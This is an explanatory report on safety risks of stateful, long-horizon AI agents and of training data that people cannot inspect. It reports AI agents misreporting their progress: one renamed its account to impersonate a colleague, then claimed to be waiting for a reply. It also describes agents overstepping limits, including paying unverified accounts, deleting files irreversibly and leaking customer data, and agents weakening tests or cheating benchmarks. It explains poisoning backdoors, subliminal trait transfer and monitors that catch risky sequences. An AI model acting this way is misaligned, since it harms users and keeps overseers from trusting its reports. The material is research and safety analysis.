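*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A new session would have cleared the agent's false belief that it had asked the right person, but the account would have kept its new name. If the agent had saved a note that it had contacted Alex Turner, the next session would have started with the same false belief.

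In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) also count permissions, credentials and commitments as lasting state. Across 435 works, they found more attention to accumulating and retrieving state than to governing it or recovering from errors in it.

### A small risk over many steps

Suppose an agent breaks a rule on 0.5% of its steps. A test of 1,000 separate responses would find about five violations, and a developer might call the model 99.5% safe. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation in N steps is

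1 − (1 − 0.005)^N

The chance of at least one violation is then about 10% over 20 steps and 63% over 200. To keep it below 5% over 200 steps, the agent could break the rule on no more than about one step in 3,900. A developer would need about 11,700 responses without a violation to establish that rate with 95% confidence.

Real steps are not independent, so the true share of runs with at least one violation could be higher or lower than 63%. A rate of 0.5% means an average of one violation per 200-step run, but the violations may be spread unevenly. Only 10% of runs are affected if those runs average ten violations each, while all runs are affected if each has exactly one.

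Differences between tasks also lower the figure. If half of all tasks carry no risk and the other half carry a 1% risk per step, the average risk per step is still 0.5% at the start, but only 43% of 200-step runs contain a violation. The risk per step also appears to fall over time, even though no task becomes safer. Among runs that reach step 100 without a violation, it is about 0.27%, because many of the risky runs have already had one.

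Researchers have met this problem when studying how often agents fail at long tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed as a baseline that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute the task would take a human. Later analyses found that the rate seemed to decline as tasks went on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that researchers can't use pooled results to distinguish a change within each task from differences between tasks. To do that, they have to run the same task repeatedly.

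Other kinds of dependence raise the figure. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best one in this test, Qwen3 32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then inserted wrong answers into the earlier turns. The more errors a model's history contained, the less accurate it was at turn 100. Larger models were no less affected, but models trained to reason before answering largely avoided the problem.

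Arithmetic mistakes aren't safety violations, but they could lead to violations in a similar way. If the chance of a violation doubled to 1% after the first 100 steps, the 63% in the example would become 78%. If the increase began only after the first violation, the 63% wouldn't change, but more violations would follow. Wang and colleagues collect further evidence that errors make later errors more likely, but much of it is observational, and difficult tasks may cause both the early and later errors.

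An agent that corrects an early mistake can prevent some of this damage. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents usually noticed a mistake only after an error message. Without one, they caught it in about one run in seven. In 84.1% of failed runs, the final step looked correct on its own, so someone who read only that step would have missed the failure.

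### A leak made of permitted steps

Sometimes no single step breaks a rule. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to summarize customer feedback and share it with a team. The agent finds the customer records, reads them, saves them to a working file and sends the team an email containing the raw customer data through an outside service. Each action has an ordinary purpose, and a reviewer who checked every tool call separately would probably approve them all.

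Dhodapkar and Pishori track three things during a run: the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules turn these into a risk level of safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. In the example, reading personal details raises the level to mild, and saving them to a file leaves it there. Sending the email raises it to violated, because the agent has now accessed sensitive data and done something irreversible over a network.

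They model the changes in level as a Markov chain, which assumes that the chance of moving to each level depends only on the current one. From 285 runs, they estimated these chances for a single step:

| Current level | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Mild | 0% | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| Elevated | 0% | 0% | 81% | 12% | 7% |
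| Critical | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 7% |
| Violated | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

An agent at the safe level needs at least two steps to reach a violation. The chance of reaching one in two steps is about 5%, the sum of 0.32 × 0.13 (through mild) and 0.14 × 0.07 (through elevated). Multiplying the table by itself gives the chances for longer periods. From the mild level, the chance of a violation within five steps is 46%.

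This average hides large differences between tasks. Dhodapkar and Pishori collected 357 runs, using Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks.

| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation | Chance within five steps, from mild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85% |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56–67% |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | under 5% |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | under 5% |

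Their monitor uses a separate Markov chain for each type of task and raises an alarm when the predicted risk gets too high. On 72 test runs, it caught 94.7% of the violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% and wrongly flagged 38.2%. Showing it the three most recent actions raised these figures to 57.9% and 47.1%.

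Much of the monitor's success may come from information about the type of task. Across all 357 runs, a simpler rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run at the start, without using any of the steps, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The results therefore don't establish that tracking the steps adds much.

The violation rates may also be too high. The monitor records that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether the agent removed the personal details first. It could therefore count an agent that did remove them as a violator.

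Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every agent will eventually violate safety if it runs unsupervised forever. This follows from their model's assumptions that the risk level never falls and can always rise further. They acknowledge that real agents finish their tasks and stop.

### Rules about sequences

A company might want to forbid agents from emailing outsiders after reading confidential records. No list of permitted actions can express this rule exactly, because the same email is acceptable in one run and forbidden in another. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, write such rules as a function

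π(A, P, s*, Σ)

Here A is the agent, P is the sequence of steps it has completed, s* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a record shared by all of the organization's agents. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. Ordinary access control uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, so it gives the same answer whatever the agent did before.

For data leaks, Kaptein and colleagues suggest dividing the highest sensitivity level the agent has accessed by the highest level possible. An outgoing email scores 0.75 if the agent has read data at level 3 of 4, and zero if the agent has read nothing sensitive. Checking some rules also requires the shared record. For example, a bank may have to keep information about pending deals away from its traders, and two agents could together break this rule even if each stayed within its own permissions.

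The argument is logical, not experimental, and it holds for exact enforcement. A company could prevent the leak more crudely by never giving one agent access to both customer records and outgoing email, but that would also stop the agent from sharing a harmless summary.

A program can enforce most of these rules without rereading every step. It keeps a short summary, which might include the highest sensitivity level so far, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps taken. The program must check each action before it happens, and an agent that can write code might find a way around these checks. Kaptein and colleagues leave this problem open.

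### Long conversations

Chatbots lost some of the protection of statelessness even before they had tools, because each reply depends on the conversation so far. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, the model might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI published this in August 2025, after what it called heartbreaking cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. It did not say how often the safeguards failed.

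Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much ordinary reliability models lose when instructions arrive in pieces. They split instructions for six kinds of task and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, average performance fell from 90% with the full instruction to 65% with the pieces. Models often guessed the missing details early and then relied too heavily on their first attempts.

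Most of the decline was in consistency. The models' best attempts were only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew a lot. Performance fell even in conversations of two turns, so length can't be the only cause. The results show that a score on complete, single requests can be a poor guide to how a model performs in conversation. The tests covered tasks such as writing code and database queries, so they don't show that safeguards weaken in the same way.

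*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to safety, because it tests medical questions. The study presented possible answers to 17 models one after another instead of all at once. The models became less accurate and less likely to decline to answer when the suggested answer was wrong. Models that first declined and then switched accepted wrong suggestions about as often as right ones.

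Longer inputs don't always make models more compliant. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) describes agents whose refusal rates shifted unpredictably as their context grew, and some refused much more often. A higher refusal rate isn't necessarily an improvement, because the rate alone doesn't distinguish an agent that refuses at the start from one that stops halfway through, possibly after it has changed something.

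OpenAI has since reported over 95% reliability in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in cases involving suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those involving harm to others. A 95% rate can't rise by half, so the two announcements probably describe different tests or measures. Without the starting rates, the later figures don't show how often the model still fails.

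The same update gave ChatGPT more state. Someone may show signs of distress in one conversation and ask a seemingly harmless question in the next. A fully stateless system would treat the second question as harmless every time, but ChatGPT can now carry over a short "safety summary" from the first conversation. OpenAI keeps these summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns. On GPT-5.5 Instant, it reports improvements across separate conversations of 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others.

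### Memory between sessions

Memories of harmless tasks can make an agent less safe even though its parameters stay the same. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had seven models store lessons from harmless tasks, then gave them harmful tasks. All seven carried out more of the harmful tasks than before, on all three benchmarks. On one benchmark of web tasks, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%.

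The researchers ran a control to test whether longer prompts alone had caused this. GPT-4o's rate reached 51% when agents kept adding lessons as they worked, but was 38%, close to the original, when equally long instructions replaced the lessons. The researchers attribute the increase to the lessons' content, which describes how to complete tasks but rarely when to stop. Storing examples of refusals reduced the problem but made the agents refuse more harmless requests.

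*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, November 2026) reported much larger effects in newer models. In one experiment, a user gave an agent a minor coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. In a new session with the note loaded, the agent was given a simulated high-stakes task, such as a payment run, in which asking the user or running a check would have revealed a problem. With such a note, one agent sent $1.2 million to an unverified account.

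Other experiments used notes from different harmless situations. Some agents had correctly updated outdated software tests, and others had met users who complained about overly gentle feedback.

| Behavior in the later session | Model | Without memory | With its own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without a needed check | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | under 1% | 66–81% |
| Acting without a needed check | Claude Opus 4.7 | under 1% | 35–58% |
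| Changing a correct test so that it no longer detects a fault | Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 82% |
| Cheating on ImpossibleBench | Claude Opus 4.8 | 29% | 74% |
| Cheating on ImpossibleBench | Claude Fable 5 | 18% | 19% |
| Claiming flaws in sound arguments | Claude Fable 5 | at most 4% | 54% |

The notes that made Opus 4.8 cheat did not have that effect on Fable 5, but the notes about feedback did affect it. A model that does well with one kind of memory may therefore do badly with another.

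The agents often wrote notes that were too general. A scoring model rated 93% of 599 notes broader than the users' original instructions. But more accurate notes wouldn't fully solve the problem. When Liang and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 the original transcript in place of a note, the models still acted without a needed check in 10% to 60% of cases.

These rates probably overstate the risk in ordinary use. Liang and colleagues designed the tasks to expose the problem and loaded every note automatically, while a deployed system might not retrieve a note about deleting files when it handles a payment. Five of the six models also came from one developer, Anthropic. Still, the sessions that produced the notes contained no attack or harmful request, so a filter for malicious content would have found nothing to remove.

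Agents can also draw the wrong lessons from their mistakes. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) studied agents that updated their memory, skills or surrounding software after failed attempts, while their parameters stayed frozen. The agents could then complete some of the tasks they had failed, but they rarely got better at new ones and sometimes got worse. The researchers found guidance likely to cause further failures in 23% to 43% of the updates they reviewed, depending on the model and setup. One agent turned advice to go back before starting a new search into a rule to always go back from a results page. Like the overly broad notes about confirmation, this rule left out the condition that made the original advice sensible.

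The agents learned more that helped them on new tasks when they could study successful attempts. This may conflict with safety, because records of those attempts are full of instructions for completing tasks, and the April study attributed unsafe behavior to that kind of content.

It's also hard to predict when an agent's memory will become a problem. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports that violations became more common as agents accumulated experience, regardless of the order in which they acquired it. In an experiment from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), safety stayed stable and then collapsed at round 60, so a test at round 50 would have given no warning.

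### Resets and frozen memory

Developers can recover some of the old protection by starting a new session for each task. This removes earlier mistakes and planted instructions from the context, but leaves saved notes and changes made outside the session in place. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

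A reset can cause new harm. An agent restored to a point before it made a payment has no record of the payment and may make it again. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the action's external effect in 53% of trials. To prevent this, developers need a record of completed actions that survives the reset. Resets also erase useful information, including the warning signs that OpenAI's safety summaries preserve.

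Researchers commonly freeze an agent's memory for testing. In their October study, Zhao and colleagues kept each agent's notes and skills unchanged while measuring its performance on new tasks, so every task started from the same state and others could repeat the test. But the score describes the agent with that particular memory, and an agent in use keeps writing to its memory. This also complicates any legal approval based on the score.

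Developers could rerun their safety tests after every update, but an agent that updates its memory after every task would need a full round of tests each time. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) proposes a smaller check. The agent tries each new lesson in a temporary copy of its state, and saves the lesson only if it passes tests for unsafe shortcuts and overly broad rules. This led to fewer violations than other ways of updating memory. Correcting stored memories can also help. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of misleading memories, correction worked better across nine models than adding safety instructions to the prompt.

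Checking each memory separately has the same weakness as checking each action separately. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes research in which individually harmless experiences became harmful when an agent used them together. A new lesson could therefore pass its test and still cause harm when combined with one the agent saves later.

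## Training data that people selected and could inspect

Training examples that each look harmless can cause harm in combination, as can an agent's stored lessons. This seemed a minor worry in supervised learning. If people had chosen the examples and written the labels, other people could read them, record their sources and remove the bad ones before training. The model might still learn something wrong, but only from data that people could inspect.

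### What a datasheet asks for

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that the makers of every dataset support this kind of inspection with a standard document that answers more than fifty questions in seven groups. Makers of electronic components publish a similar document, called a datasheet, for each part, with its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses.

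| Group | Examples of what the makers explain |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Why they created the dataset and who paid for it |
| Composition | What each example is, which errors they know of, and whether the sample represents the larger set |
| Collection | How they got the examples, who did the work for what pay, and whether the people in the data consented |
| Cleaning and labeling | What they changed or removed, and whether they kept the raw data |
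| Uses | Which tasks the dataset is unsuitable for |
| Distribution | Who may have it, and under what license |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors and how users hear about it |

Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset makers to answer the questions themselves, not have software do it, so that they would think about what they were collecting, ideally before they started, and change their plans if necessary. They also named some limits. A datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains. Someone who scrapes a website often can't ask the people in the data for consent. And if a dataset changes constantly, the questions have to change too, for example from how many examples there are to how many arrive per second.

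Datasheets are still recommended practice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organizations require a datasheet before adding any training dataset to their registries. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) concludes that a few extra questions would make datasheets good security documents too. Both recommendations assume that someone knows what is in the dataset.

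### How much curation there had been

The assumption that people had selected the training data and could inspect it was often only partly true of labeled datasets. Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets because machine learning had no standard way to document data, and they chose their two worked examples largely because the creators had documented those datasets unusually well. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) provides full datasheets for three popular datasets but uses a much shorter format for the rest, because full ones took too much work.

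People inspected larger datasets less closely. ImageNet's creators collected photographs through web searches and paid online workers to check that each one matched its category. For the earlier 80 Million Tiny Images, a program searched the web for tens of thousands of nouns and labeled each image with the noun used to find it. MIT withdrew it in 2020 after researchers found slurs among the labels. The dataset's creators explained that the images were too numerous and too small for people to find all the offensive ones by hand. Software supplied many of the labels even for the chest X-rays.

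People who built large labeled datasets mostly selected sources and categories, not individual examples. But the dataset was still a fixed file, so anyone who doubted a label could compare it with the picture. Researchers later did this to estimate ImageNet's error rate.

### Crawls, model-written text and trajectories

With language models, training data first became too large for people to read. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 500 billion tokens of web text. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need roughly 12,500 years to read that much. Developers rely on automatic filters instead. Here, a list of blocked terms flagged 9.3% of the text as related to AI, and the researchers could check the list and a sample of the flagged text.

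Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. Tice and colleagues had six models produce nearly 15 million documents. In distillation, a model called the student learns to imitate the outputs of another, called the teacher. This is a common way to make a smaller or cheaper model.

In RL fine-tuning, the model writes the training text during training, so nobody can read it beforehand. The text also changes as the model changes, so a sample from the first day of training may look nothing like one from the last. An inspector can still study the environment and the grader before training, and might find a loophole that would reward an exploit.

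| Training data | What an inspector can still examine | What inspection can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | The sources, the filtering rules and a sample | Rare documents |
| Text from another model | The teacher, its instructions and a sample | Traits that leave no readable trace |
| Trajectories from RL | The environment, the grader and a sample of attempts | Attempts the model has not made yet |

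### Preferences hidden in numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which *Nature* published in 2026, that a model can pick up a teacher's trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the basic experiment:

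1. They told a model that it loved a certain animal, which made it the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
3. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They trained a copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. They asked the student for its favorite animal, and compared it with a control student whose teacher had received no such instruction.

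For most animals, students named their teacher's favorite more often than the controls did. The effect was stronger for politicians. A Qwen2.5 7B student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after learning from a teacher that favored him, compared with about 0.06% for the control. The original study had found that misalignment could spread this way too, and that traits could pass through code and written reasoning, not only through numbers.

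An inspector would have learned almost nothing from reading the number sequences. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's sequences from control sequences, and its AUC was 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5. They concluded that the two kinds of data were not meaningfully separable. That conclusion is right for a single sequence, but a student learns from thousands. Over 10,000 sequences of each kind, an AUC of 0.53 would be about seven standard errors above chance. An inspector with clean data for comparison may therefore be able to detect a difference between the full datasets.

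Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by the student and teacher having started from the same parameters. A simplified version of the argument takes only a few lines. Call the shared starting parameters θ₀, and suppose that the trait moves the teacher a small distance δ, to θ₀ + δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ, where the matrix J records how each output responds to a small change in each parameter. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

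η · JᵀJδ

The overlap between this change and the teacher's own shift is

δ · (η · JᵀJδ) = η · ‖Jδ‖²

which can't be negative. The student moves in the teacher's direction, or at worst sideways, whatever the input is about. Lists of numbers are enough if the trait alters the teacher's numbers even slightly. The argument covers one small step and doesn't predict how strongly the trait will show up in behavior. It also gives no reason to expect transfer between models that started from different parameters.

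### Where the transfer fails

The effect is far from universal. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral 8B, and a weaker one when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers. Some Qwen students became less likely to name the teacher's animal.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original parameters alone and trains a small set of added ones. A setting called the rank determines how many are added. In the experiments, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when all the parameters were trained. It also depended on the wording around the question. One Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same standing instructions as its training, but in only 12.9% when the test had none. The original model's rate was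 8.9%.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer when they trained all the parameters of a small model, Pythia-160M. LoRA therefore isn't necessary for transfer, although it may matter a great deal in the models that Nief and colleagues used.

Researchers also disagree about whether a trait can pass between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Tang and colleagues ran many more combinations of models and settings, and counted the runs in which a student's preference for the target animal was stronger than every control's.

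| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student exceeded every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

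The number of such runs was well above chance in every row, so a shared starting point isn't necessary. But the typical effect between unrelated models was small, and an experiment with only a few runs could easily miss it. Using an unrelated teacher gives a developer considerable but incomplete protection.

Tang and colleagues also looked for what carries the preference. They took number lists from a model without the trait and replaced each number with a random one, drawn according to how often the biased teacher used each number. These lists kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. For some models, then, much of the signal is in how often each number appears, which software could check. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes research on finding such signals in averages over a whole dataset.

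In a newer form of distillation, the student writes the training text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for each next word. Counting would not help here, because an inspector would be reading the student's own writing. Preferences still passed to the student, with less training than number lists required.

### A habit of deleting things

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) found in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* that a dangerous habit can spread in a similar way to a harmless fondness for owls. They trained a Llama 3.1 8B agent to prefer destructive actions, such as deleting a file when it could archive it instead. The agent then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as listing records. The researchers filtered out every plan that contained a word related to deletion or named a destructive tool, and trained a student model on the rest.

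The student was tested on ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could carry out its actions and see the results. It irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of the runs, compared with 6.4% for the original model. Part of that increase was unrelated to the habit, since a control student, whose teacher had learned to take reversible actions in the same format, destroyed something in 11.2% of the runs. The difference between the two students was about 23 percentage points.

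Adding a language model as a second reviewer of the filtered plans did not help. It caught all five destructive examples that the researchers had written to test it, but removed only one of 1,200 real plans. In a simpler test that recorded only the student's first choice of action, the average rate of destructive choices was 35.5% before this review and 41.8% after it. The rise probably means little, because the rate before the review ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% between training runs.

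The filter may have helped pass on the teacher's habit of deleting things. It removed more plans for tasks where the teacher was more likely to delete something, so the mix of remaining tasks reflected the habit even though each remaining plan was safe. This can't be the whole explanation, because larger models still passed on the habit when the filter kept most of their plans.

Students rarely destroyed anything when the instructions explicitly forbade it. When Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to be destructive only after a trigger phrase, its students did not inherit the behavior, although that teacher's habit may have been too weak to pass on. Inspectors have reason to test the teacher as well as read its output, because the original teacher's destructive habit was easy to see in its behavior.

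### Two hundred and fifty documents

An attacker can also plant text that any reader would find suspicious, and rely on nobody reading it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how much text this takes. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack counted as successful if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise.

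Planting 100 malicious documents in the training data failed to corrupt the models, but planting 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made larger models harder to corrupt because they train on more text.

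On these figures, reading a random sample gives little protection. If clean documents have the same average length as the planted ones, the 13-billion-parameter model's data contained about 155 million documents. An inspector who read 10,000 of them would have a 1.6% chance of seeing at least one planted document. A 95% chance would require reading about 1.8 million, compared with about 85,000 for the 600-million-parameter model. The number of documents an inspector must read for the same chance of detection grows in proportion to the dataset, even though the attacker's work does not increase.

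A program could search all the documents and easily detect random tokens. An attacker who wanted to teach a model something subtler could plant fluent text instead. Souly and colleagues tested a related attack on fine-tuning data, planting examples that taught a model to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared. Success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

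The study doesn't establish that 250 documents could corrupt a commercial chatbot. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the effect survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, and earlier research on this question is inconclusive. In a separate experiment, they used a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. More complicated behavior might also take more documents to teach.

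### What selection can still do

Developers can still change a model's behavior by choosing its data, even when they can't read all of it. Tice and colleagues tested whether models misbehave partly because they read so much about misbehaving AI. They trained four versions of the same model and gave each one thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown. Synthetic training documents described AI systems in the same situations as one set of these scenarios. A second set, drawn from textbooks, had no matching documents.

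| Training data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus about 1% documents on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus about 1% documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, and the improvement carried over to the second set of questions and persisted after further training. When both models had received the same further training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary web text. *Pretraining on Aligned AI Data Dramatically Reduces Misalignment*, a forum post about the paper, said that the major labs seemed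 to be paying attention.

OpenAI tried the method and got weaker results, which it reported in March 2026 in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* It trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI, another on as many about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. It then trained all three with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, without safety training. On the multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked as expected, but with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, the two copies trained on documents about AI behaved about equally well on most tests. In tests of agents, all three had similar average scores.

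OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of these documents, compared with about 5.5 billion in the original experiment, which may have been too few. Adding them late is a less likely cause, because Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from documents added in the last tenth of pretraining. Multiple-choice questions also measure only what a model says it would do, and the earlier experiments with tools showed how far that can differ from what it does. There is good evidence that selected text changes a model's answers in situations like those it has read about, but only weak evidence that it changes an agent's actions.

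Removing a subject from the training data can reduce a specific ability. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks before it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, because it planned to let anyone download the model's parameters by November 4. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot cut the material from both the training text and the reinforcement learning environments. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) gives results from the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%, so the failure rate doubled.

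The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%. K3.1 Pro therefore gained far more hacking ability from its other training than Moonshot took away by removing data. Moonshot had deliberately kept the model's general coding skills, and anyone who understands programs well can work out how to break some of them. *Beyond Safe Data* argues more generally that a model may combine harmless knowledge into unsafe behavior, so filtering out every unsafe document would not be enough. It proposes adding short comments throughout the training data on the safety of the preceding text. These comments made small models better at recognizing unsafe content.

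## Testing a finished model on held-out examples

Developers who can't read all of a model's training data have to test the model to find out what it does. Most tests still work like the chest X-ray study. Developers keep some examples out of training, run the finished model on them and count the errors. Researchers made this their standard of proof in the late 1980s, when the main complaint about AI was that it didn't work.

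### How a funding agency changed the field

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces testing on held-out examples to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had funded much of American AI research since the 1960s. For decades, DARPA gave leading researchers large grants with few conditions. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, its program managers often lacked the expertise to evaluate the work and judged it partly by how nervous the speaker looked. Most of the promised results did not arrive, and by the late 1980s much of the funding was gone.

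Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, proposed a competition in which teams would write programs to transcribe recordings the teams had never heard. The team whose program got the most words right would win the grant. Another manager, Charles Wayne, organized the first contest in 1987. A statistical model from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. Five more teams entered the next year, and the statistical approach, which some linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", won easily.

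The same program paid for TIMIT, one of the oldest speech benchmarks. The textbook chapter *Datasets* describes it as ten sentences from each of 630 speakers, already divided into a training set and a test set. About 70% of the speakers were men, 92% were white, and most worked for Texas Instruments. The test recordings were new to the models, but they came from the same narrow group of people.

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks displaced other forms of evaluation because they let researchers make progress without first agreeing on a theory of intelligence. Peer review weighs many qualities, such as simplicity and explanatory power, and can take years to settle a question, whereas a benchmark gives a single number immediately. Funders could track that number over time, and researchers came to like it too. *Datasets* quotes the linguist Kenneth Church recalling that people who had objected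 to being tested twice a year began testing themselves every hour.

The practice then spread to other fields. In the ImageNet competition, held yearly from 2010 to 2017, models sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A leading result on a benchmark became almost a requirement for publication. Koch and Peterson see a gain in this but also a loss, since researchers had less reason to pursue qualities that accuracy doesn't measure, such as how easily a model can be explained. Anyone who now wants to argue that a model is safe because of how it works has less research to draw on.

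### Why reused test sets kept working

Statisticians had advised researchers to keep test data in a "vault" and use it once, but benchmark users put it online and, according to *Datasets*, ran tens of thousands of evaluations on the popular sets. Developers who repeatedly change a model after seeing its test score may be fitting it to the test, even if they never train on a test example. Someone could submit random answers thousands of times, keep those that score above average, and combine them to get a high but meaningless score.

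Some reuse does little harm. Suppose researchers choose k models before seeing any scores and test them all on the same n examples. With 95% confidence, no model's true error rate exceeds its measured one by more than

ε = √(ln(20k) / 2n)

With 10,000 test examples, this margin is 1.2 percentage points for one model and only 2.5 for 10,000 models. But benchmark users choose each model after seeing how the earlier ones scored, and the formula doesn't cover that.

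Repeated testing on the same held-out examples did less damage than the theory allowed. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined over 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants repeatedly tested their models on one hidden set of examples and the organizers chose the winner using another. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Datasets* describes a stricter check by Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar, who rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and a smaller image benchmark by following the original procedures. Every model did worse on the new images, with a drop about as large as the gain from five years of research, but the models that had done better on the old images also did better on the new ones.

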